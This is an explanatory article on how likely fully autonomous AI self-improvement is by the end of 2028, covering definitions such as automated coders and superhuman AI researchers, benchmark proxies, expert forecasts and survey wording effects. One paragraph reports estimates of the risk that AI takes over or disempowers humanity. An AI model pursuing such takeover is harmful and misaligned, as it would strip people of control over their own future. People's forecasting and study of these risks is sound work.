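# How likely is autonomous AI self-improvement within two years?

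## What would count as autonomous AI self-improvement?

Autonomous AI self-improvement means that AI systems do all the work of AI research and train a more capable successor, without needing human researchers. Researchers also call this full recursive self-improvement, or RSI. AI companies already use their current models to help build the next ones, and some researchers and forecasters think that humans could become unnecessary for that work by the end of 2028.

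The idea dates to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces later talk of a "singularity" to this paper. The present debate is about a narrower machine, one that is capable enough at AI research, which might come earlier than the one Good imagined.

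People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for two different claims. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to early signs, reported by the AI company Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reserved the term for systems that build more powerful versions of themselves without human intervention. Someone who announces that RSI has begun may mean only that AI is helping with AI research, which hardly anyone disputes, while the stricter claim is still an open question.

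Even the stricter claim is ambiguous, because it could mean that no human is needed or that no human is involved. A company might keep people in charge of every training run for safety, long after its AI could do the work alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, speaks of "no-human-involved" research, but *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) describes this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which is a test of ability.

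### From assistance to an intelligence explosion

Imagine a laboratory with 100 software engineers, 20 researchers and one building full of chips. A researcher there suspects that a different mix of training data would improve the next model. She decides what to compare, an AI system writes most of the code and launches the runs, an engineer steps in when something breaks, and she works out what the results mean. This is assistance. Clark points out that much of an AI researcher's day consists of jobs that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and an assistant can take over a lot of those without anyone handing it the project. Most of the AI contribution at Anthropic was still of this kind in October 2026, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

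The next step is the automated coder. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The company need not lay anyone off, and some of the engineers might still be useful, as long as losing all of them would hurt the company less than losing the AI. An earlier definition, in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), also limits computing power, requiring the AI to match the human coders, working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's total.

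At this point the laboratory could do without its engineers, but it would still need its 20 researchers, and might need them more than before. Suppose the building can run ten large experiments at a time. When each took a month to code, that was plenty. Now each takes an afternoon to code, and the researchers have 200 ready to go, so somebody has to choose which ten to run. The ability to choose promising questions and experiments, and to drop the failing ones, is called research taste, and an AI system can be a superb programmer without having much of it.

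A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, is one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the AI Futures Project's version, the system must also qualify as an automated coder, and its research taste must equal that of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the very best one. A laboratory with such a system could do without its human researchers. People would still handle work other than research, which includes paying the electricity bill, allotting chips and deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

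The SAR is a convenient marker for full automation of research, but self-improvement may not require it. Clark argues that AI mostly advances through unglamorous work, in which researchers take a system that performs well, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, a system with ordinary research taste could keep improving its successors, though more slowly than one with original ideas. A company would not prefer it to the world's best researchers, so it would fail the SAR test, but it might still train a better model without human help.

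Reaching SAR also does not mean that a successor exists. SAR is an ability, and before a system could use it to train a successor with no human involved, the laboratory's directors would have to give it the chips for long enough to complete a training run. They might refuse, or the run might fail or produce a model no better than the system that trained it. Clark expects a proof of concept with a smaller model to be easier than the same feat at the frontier, where models cost far more and depend on the work of many people. Training a small, weak model autonomously would be impressive for a frontier system, but it would not count as self-improvement because the new model would be less capable than the system that trained it.

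An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven progress makes further progress faster and faster, so it requires more than one good successor. Suppose the laboratory's AI takes 12 months to double its capabilities. If every later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the first three take about 29 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If every later doubling takes 120% as long, because the easy discoveries have already been made, the first three take about 44 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research. Some simulations with the AI Futures Project's model went from SAR to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task) within months, while others stalled until more computing power arrived.

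Forecasts also often refer to top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is AI able to automate all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project places it after the SAR, since a system might be able to run an AI laboratory and still be a poor lawyer or architect. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects the gap to be short because the SAR would soon start working on better AI. This is a prediction about how quickly AI would improve itself, and it doesn't follow from the definitions.

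The sequence will probably be less tidy than this suggests. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop that begins well before full automation, in which a company hands AI a large share of its coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and takes on a larger share, and so on. Mowshowitz similarly says that RSI will not start at a precise moment. Forecasters still need a milestone with a date, and they can reasonably disagree about whether a half-automated laboratory has reached it.

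### What the measurements measure

There is no direct measure of how close a laboratory is to autonomy, so forecasters use proxies. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rated tasks by how long a human expert needs for them, from software chores that take a few seconds to research problems that experts can make progress on in eight hours. A model that succeeds at half of the four-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of four hours.

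The four hours refer to how long a task takes a human. The model may finish it in ten minutes or run all night. Clark defines the measure correctly but a few lines later calls it the "length of time that AI systems can work independently", which is a different thing. The success rate matters at least as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% for that model, which has since been overtaken. Even 80% is low for a laboratory that wants to leave its AI unattended. If a task has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success and no chance to correct a mistake, all five succeed about a third of the time.

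Test tasks also differ from everyday research. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically graded benchmarks favour clear-cut problems, while real research is messy, so time horizons overstate the models' abilities. Time horizons also become less informative as strong models outgrow the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

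Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models from different years on the same scale. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, that also covers its unreleased models. A single score on either index means little by itself, so people watch how many points are gained per year and whether that rate is increasing. Like the time horizon, the index is skewed towards work that is easy to check, and METR warned that the AECI might overstate real improvement for that reason, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

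Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If the imagined laboratory uses three times as much computing on its next model, and a better method gets the same result from half the computing, effective compute has grown sixfold. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers need to test ideas, not counting the final training run. In the story above, experiment compute ran short when code became easy to produce.

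That shortage is also why two much-quoted numbers about the same company can differ by a factor of six. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster overall AI capability improves compared with an earlier baseline. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports both numbers from METR's assessment. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated their own productivity at around 12 times normal, while the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year before.

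A large labour uplift can produce a much smaller acceleration in research, so the first should not be read as the second. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of human work and four of waiting for the chips. If people become 12 times faster, the human work shrinks to half a week and the project takes four and a half weeks, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even with infinitely fast people it would take four weeks, a gain of 2.5 times. This estimate is crude. A laboratory with staff time to spare would look for research that needs fewer chips, which would increase the gain, while ideas that get harder to find would reduce it.

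Another reason for caution about the twelvefold figure is that it came from informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR regarded as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) notes that this does not amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. His own modelling still gives a researcher uplift above two if the new code is as good as the old, though colleagues at METR disagree with him. A controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI would measure the uplift more cleanly. METR considers that hard to organise, The Decoder reports, and in some of METR's earlier work people with AI did worse than people alone.

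Faster growth in AI capabilities does not by itself show that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and checked which better predicted unseen data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, which it attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration without any help from AI.

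### How to read a forecast

The simplest forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date. A forecaster who says "30% by the end of 2028" expects about three in ten claims made with that confidence to come true. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that alone doesn't make the forecaster wrong.

Many forecasters give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median doesn't show how sure they are, so careful forecasters also give a range. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the automated coder, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. This median still leaves room for an earlier arrival. A straight line between his 10th percentile and his median gives a little over 20% by the end of 2028. Lifland's own model had a median of late 2030,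 but he chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. When someone quotes his forecast, it is worth checking which median they mean.

A forecast's most likely year can also differ from its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 5% to 2031, and spreads the other 50% over later decades. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median falls at the end of 2031. People have repeatedly confused the two when discussing *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes 2027 as the study's most likely year for AI to automate coding, and quotes the study's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, saying that the team's timelines were already longer than that when it published.

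Some forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Someone who gives autonomous self-improvement a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and who thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, has an overall probability of 45%. That person could honestly give either 60% or 45% when asked how likely autonomous self-improvement is.

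The two-year window here runs from December 2026 to the end of 2028, about 25 months. Most published estimates were made before it began. A forecast for the end of 2028 covered 36 months if it was made at the end of 2025 and about 32 if it was made in May 2026, so the same percentage implies a different expected pace. A forecaster might have given 50% at the end of 2025, thinking the event equally likely to happen in any month if it had not happened already. After a year with no event and no news, that forecaster should give 37% for the remaining two years. In practice there is always news, and it can change a forecast much more than the passage of time does.

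## What probabilities have experts given?

In spring 2026, two people published a probability that AI systems would be able to do all of AI research by the end of 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave about 60%, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research gave a little under 30%. Most other published figures are for a different date or a different event, and several well-known forecasters have given dates without probabilities. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, several forecasters moved to earlier dates, and some now think AI research is more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027.

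### Clark and Greenblatt on the end of 2028

Clark's essay of 4 May 2026 gives a probability of about 60% ("60%+" in an earlier passage) that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train a successor version of itself autonomously. He did not expect this in 2026 and gave it a 30% chance in 2027. If 2027 passes without it, those numbers leave about a 43% chance for 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points), so he thinks the odds rise from one year to the next.

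His argument starts with engineering. AI systems are software, and models have become very good at writing software. SWE-Bench tests whether they can fix real problems reported in software projects, and the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in spring 2026.

Other tests come closer to research. In CORE-Bench, a model has to get the code behind a published paper running and then answer questions about the results. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would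 need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

PostTrainBench is the test that most resembles building a successor. An AI system has to improve a small language model, which has had only its basic training, on a given benchmark. In April 2026 the best systems scored 25–28%, about half the 51% scored by the versions that human researchers had made. Clark already considers this a meaningful result, since those researchers are talented people at leading laboratories. But the models being improved had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

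Clark concludes that AI can automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. His argument for extending automation from engineering to research relies on his view that AI advances mostly through unglamorous engineering. He favours 2028 over 2027 because he thinks research also needs some creativity, and he found only faint signs of it in AI. When a team of mathematicians used a Gemini model on around 700 of the open problems associated with Paul Erdős, they got 13 solutions and thought one of them was interesting. Ten years after the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, people still cite that move as the standard example of machine insight, which Clark counts as evidence against his own view.

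It is hard to say whether Clark's evidence justifies 60% or 40%. He does not calculate the number, and almost every test he cites has a clear goal and a score, while a researcher deciding what to work on next has neither. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley objected on roughly these grounds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but doubts that they will acquire research taste or the ability to develop a long-term research agenda. If he is right, a laboratory in 2028 might have automated most of its staff's working hours but still need a few senior people, in which case the event Clark describes would not have happened.

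The evidence on creativity has changed since Clark wrote. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, cites OpenAI's announcement that AI had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved the problem without that ability. This weakens one of Clark's reasons for caution about 2027, though a laboratory still has to decide which questions to ask.

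Clark also says that if AI research has not been automated by the end of 2028, he would take it as a sign of a fundamental deficiency in the current technological paradigm, which human inventors would have to fix. So the other 40% of his forecast is probably not concentrated in 2029 and 2030. He seems to expect automated AI research either soon or after a wait that nobody can estimate.

About a month earlier, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) looked at much the same progress and gave half the probability. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. He warned that his guesses were "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they tend to change when he thinks about them again.

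Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that were easy and cheap to check and did not need many new ideas. That is a bolder claim about coding than any in Clark's essay, so the gap between their forecasts probably comes from the rest of the work, where answers are slow or expensive to check and new ideas are needed. Both forecasts predate METR's report.

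### New estimates after METR's report

METR's report of 5 November 2026 attributed most of the current speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project released new forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

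They call SAR in 2027 "likely" and give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, the AI that could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. Since the project places TED-AI after SAR, each forecaster's probability for SAR by that date must be at least as high as the one for TED-AI. Their probabilities for the end of 2028 must be higher still, by whatever chance they assign to arrival during that extra year.

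The team said that it had published in a hurry and that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It also named METR's report as the biggest single influence on the new dates. If that report overstated how much AI was contributing at Anthropic, much of the revision would have to be undone.

Kokotajlo sounded slightly less sure on 27 November. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he says that full automation of the AI research process is "slightly more likely than not in 2027" but might come in 2028 or 2029 instead. This is hard to reconcile with the 65% at the top of the project's range for TED-AI, if that figure was his. He may have been speaking imprecisely, or allowing for a slowdown that the written forecast excludes.

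Mowshowitz thinks the project went a little too far. He puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. On 2028, which is more relevant to the two-year window, he says that if nobody did anything to slow AI down, having nothing close to an SAR by the end of the year would be "surprising to me but not shocking". He gives no probability for this, and people use "surprising" for anything from a 30% chance to a 5% chance.

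Paul Christiano put the chance of a more extreme event, superintelligence within one year, at "maybe a 1/3" on the current trajectory and without a slowdown (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means systems much better than humans at almost everything. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on OpenAI's board and helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, but he was speaking as a private citizen on 16 November. AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science had shifted his view, as had the reports from METR and Anthropic, according to the longer extracts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

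Christiano expects superintelligence to come through the automation of AI research. On that route, autonomous self-improvement would have to come first or at about the same time, so his probability for it within a year can hardly be much below a third. His probability for two years should be higher, but he did not give one. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the summary of his Hinton Lectures that introduces Christiano (2026) says that much faster gains in capability are likely within the next year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research, but a laboratory could see such gains while people still did part of the research.

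He has also given two estimates of the risk of AI takeover, which are easy to confuse with the one-third but don't estimate when AI research will be automated. He puts the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A Mother Jones article on the November warnings describes the idea of an AI overthrowing a government within six months as an outlier, even among people who worry about AI takeover. It reports that most of them think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

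### Dates without probabilities

Patel shortened his forecast in the autumn. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he thought AI systems as good as the best humans at AI research were "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

He reasons that AI research suits AI's current strengths better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a machine that works through conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI laboratories mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. A very persistent system with wide knowledge of neighbouring fields could find many small improvements this way. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks that people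 could have invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, two years earlier.

Patel does not say how confident he is. "A couple of years" from November 2026 ends close to the end of 2028, so his central guess falls at about the edge of the two-year window. Reading that as a 50% probability would attribute to him an estimate he did not give.

Ajeya Cotra writes in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that "if acceleration compounds", "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Cotra works at METR, though she did not work on the assessment of Anthropic or see its unredacted version. Her statement is not a forecast of superintelligence by November 2027, because she is describing what would happen if the trend continued, and by calling the extrapolation naive she signals that she would not simply bet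 on it.

AI companies' own statements are also hard to convert into probabilities. Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to work out how likely the company thought this was. Some statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, such as "we expect", suggested a probability above 50%, but others did not. The post also forecast that events would clearly falsify the prediction by the middle of 2027. Companies also announce targets, which show where they are spending effort, but a company can set a target it expects to miss. Clark cites OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and counts the money going into such projects as a reason to expect progress.

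### Sceptics and forecasts of general AI

Unlike most sceptics, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has given a number. In his November conversation with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he put the chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years at maybe 10–20%. In this scenario, AI systems with a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data would keep finding ways to use that computing power better. Each improvement would help produce the next, for many orders of magnitude, before the process died down. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. He thinks there is too little evidence so far to give this scenario a high probability.

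Erdil's 10–20% is for a singularity, which is much more demanding than autonomous self-improvement, since AI could take over all the research at a laboratory without setting one off. His figure therefore does not rule out a higher probability of autonomous self-improvement. The deadline is also unclear, because three years from November 2026 runs almost to the end of 2029, while Patel's introduction to the episode gives Erdil's figure as around 20% before 2029.

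Patel had expected a debate but found that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a lot. Kokotajlo gives more than 50% to the outcome that Erdil puts at around 20%, and both said the difference was not huge. They agreed that either probability is high enough that society needs a plan.

Most other sceptics have published arguments without probabilities. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises several of them. Ramez Naam argues that an explosion is not imminent, partly because AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Neither summary includes a percentage. People who think about AI timelines in probabilities more often expect something to happen, so any list of numerical forecasts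 will make early dates look more likely than experts as a whole consider them.

Some forecasts cited in this debate are about general AI and do not mention self-improvement as a separate event. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures predate METR's report. Recursive self-improvement is one of his reasons for thinking AGI might come early, and he calls its speed one of the biggest blank spots in his model. In the future he considers most likely, AI systems match the top human researchers at AI safety work in the early 2030s.

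AGI by this definition might come after autonomous self-improvement, as the AI Futures Project expects of TED-AI. It might also come first, if a system good enough for 90% of office jobs still lacked the research taste to replace a laboratory's best scientists. A forecast of AGI is some evidence of how fast a person expects AI to improve, but it can't be used as a forecast of automated AI research.

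### The estimates side by side

In the table, estimates labeled "self-improvement" are about AI doing AI research without human researchers, or about the feedback loop that might follow. Estimates labeled "General AI" are about what AI can do across other kinds of work.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Condition | Probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 4 May 2026 | A frontier model can autonomously train its successor | None stated | 30% for 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 | Self-improvement |
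| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | By 6 April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | None stated | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 | Self-improvement |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 | Self-improvement |
| Kokotajlo, speaking to Patel | 27 November 2026 | Full automation of the AI research process | None stated with the figure | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Self-improvement |
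| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | None stated with the figure | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under | Self-improvement |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | 27 November 2026 | Software-only singularity | None stated | Maybe 10–20% over three years | Self-improvement |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | General AI |
| Christiano, speaking to Patel | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Current trajectory, no slowdown | Maybe 1/3 within one year | General AI, reached through automated research |
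| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | Before METR's report | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 25% by 2027; 50% by 2034; 75% by 2045 | General AI |

Averaging these probabilities would be wrong because they are mostly for different events or dates. Only Clark and Greenblatt gave numbers for nearly the same event by the same date, and their numbers differ by a factor of two. Most of the November estimates of automated research stop at the end of 2027, a year before the two-year window closes. Someone who says "slightly more likely than not in 2027" must give a higher probability for the end of 2028, but the table doesn't show how much higher.

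The forecasters have also been reading and talking to one another. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. Cotra and Christiano are married, according to Mother Jones. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. The November revisions rely heavily on the same METR report, from which Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. When several of these people move their dates forward in the same month, it is therefore much weaker evidence than if each had done so independently.

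### Turning a median into a two-year probability

When a forecaster gives only a median, getting a two-year probability from it also requires knowing how widely that person spreads the possible dates.

Suppose the median is 3.5 years away, which from December 2026 means the middle of 2030. A common assumption is that the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This fits the problem fairly well, since the wait can't be negative but could be very long. A number called sigma (σ) sets the spread. If the median is *m* years away, the probability that the event happens within *t* years is

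Φ( ln(*t*/*m*) / σ )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For two years and a median of 3.5, ln(2/3.5) is about −0.56.

With a wide spread, σ = 0.8, the value in the brackets is −0.70 and the probability is about 24%. A forecaster with this spread gives an 80% chance that the wait will be between 1.3 and 9.8 years. With a narrow spread, σ = 0.4, the value is −1.40, the probability is about 8%, and the 80% range is 2.1 to 5.8 years.

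The two forecasters have the same median, but the less certain one gives three times the probability of an event within two years. This is because the two-year deadline comes before the median, and a forecaster who is less sure of the date has to give more probability to both early and late arrivals. For a five-year deadline, which comes after the median, the less certain forecaster gives the lower probability, about 67% compared with 81%. Alexander's forecast of AGI is an example of a wide spread, with a median of 2034 and a 25% chance by 2027.

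The formula works badly for someone who sees two quite different futures as possible. Patel reports that Erdil's median for full automation, apparently of human work in general, is 2040. A lognormal curve with that median and σ = 0.8 puts only about 3% in the first three years. Yet Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity in that time, and full automation would presumably follow one fairly soon. These figures are compatible because he thinks a runaway feedback loop is possible but unlikely, and that without one full automation will take well over a decade. His probability therefore has a small peak in the next few years and a much larger one later. Clark's forecast also seems to have two peaks, but with the larger one first.

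## Why do the estimates differ and keep changing?

The estimates differ partly because the forecasters are mostly answering different questions, and partly because some of them have evidence that others can't see. Forecasters also revise their estimates. The AI Futures Project moved its dates several years later during 2025, then moved them earlier by about as much in 2026.

### Different questions and unequal evidence

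The double meaning of "recursive self-improvement" also makes polls hard to interpret. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% of them thought recursive self-improvement already existed. Another 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25. The article describes it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with less human intervention. Some respondents could have counted the help that laboratories already get from AI under such a loose definition. The poll is too small to support many other conclusions.

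Forecasters also leave out the conditions their forecasts assume. Until August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project had not settled whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some members were assuming there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adopted the second meaning, and all the project's forecasts since then assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the difference between the project's older and newer dates may therefore come from this change in what its members were predicting.

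Unequal access to evidence is harder to fix. METR's staff saw the internal evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public report, while everyone else has to decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing its best support. The choice of which models to plot can also change how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included.

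Three people with the same model and the same data still disagree, which differences in access can't explain. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They nearly agreed on how early it could come, with 10th percentiles between January and June 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. They mostly disagree about what happens if the current trend breaks. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%.

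Others, such as Naam, reject the trend itself and prefer to forecast from records of how AI companies use AI in their own work. He says the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart predicted. Starting from those records gives a later date than starting from benchmarks, even if all other assumptions are the same.

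### Who gets asked

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own work.

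Experience probably explains some of this gap. Among the staff, 59% said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and a survey of current staff can't separate the two effects.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has the same difficulty. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four more had left such companies. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five came from nonprofits, a start-up and large technology companies.

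Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. One scientist at a frontier company thought that a model which is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). They disagreed, however, about when AI would reach the last stage and what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

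There are at least two possible reasons for the split between company researchers and academics. Company researchers use stronger models than outsiders can, so they may know more. They have also chosen to work at places whose plans depend on rapid progress, which gives them more reason than academics to believe in it. We can't tell from the interviews which matters more, and the interviews took place before most of the evidence that led forecasters to change their estimates in 2026.

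Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, because of how Field and colleagues chose the participants. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They did ask participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, but people who don't take the subject seriously would probably have ignored the invitation.

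Many participants expected outsiders to know even less in future. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The share was lower in the detailed breakdown, where 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

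### How wording moves a date by decades

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an experiment within that survey that put the same question to different groups in different words.

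Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116, 69 years later. The dates ought to be close together, because a machine that can do every task can do every job.

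Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the task and occupation questions differ. Only people asked the task question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked the occupation question first had to think about particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. These steps might have reminded them of obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task".

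The second part of the experiment varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents received fixed numbers of years and gave a probability for each, such as the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years. The other half received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until each was reached, such as how long until the chance was 50%. The fixed-years group's answers put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group's put it 17 years away.

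The raw survey answers examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) show how the form of the question affects forecasts for short deadlines. Respondents asked when the chance that AI could do all tasks would reach 10% gave a median of five years. Those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 10%, which is the same probability in twice the time. When the question was about occupations, at least half of those asked for a probability within ten years answered zero.

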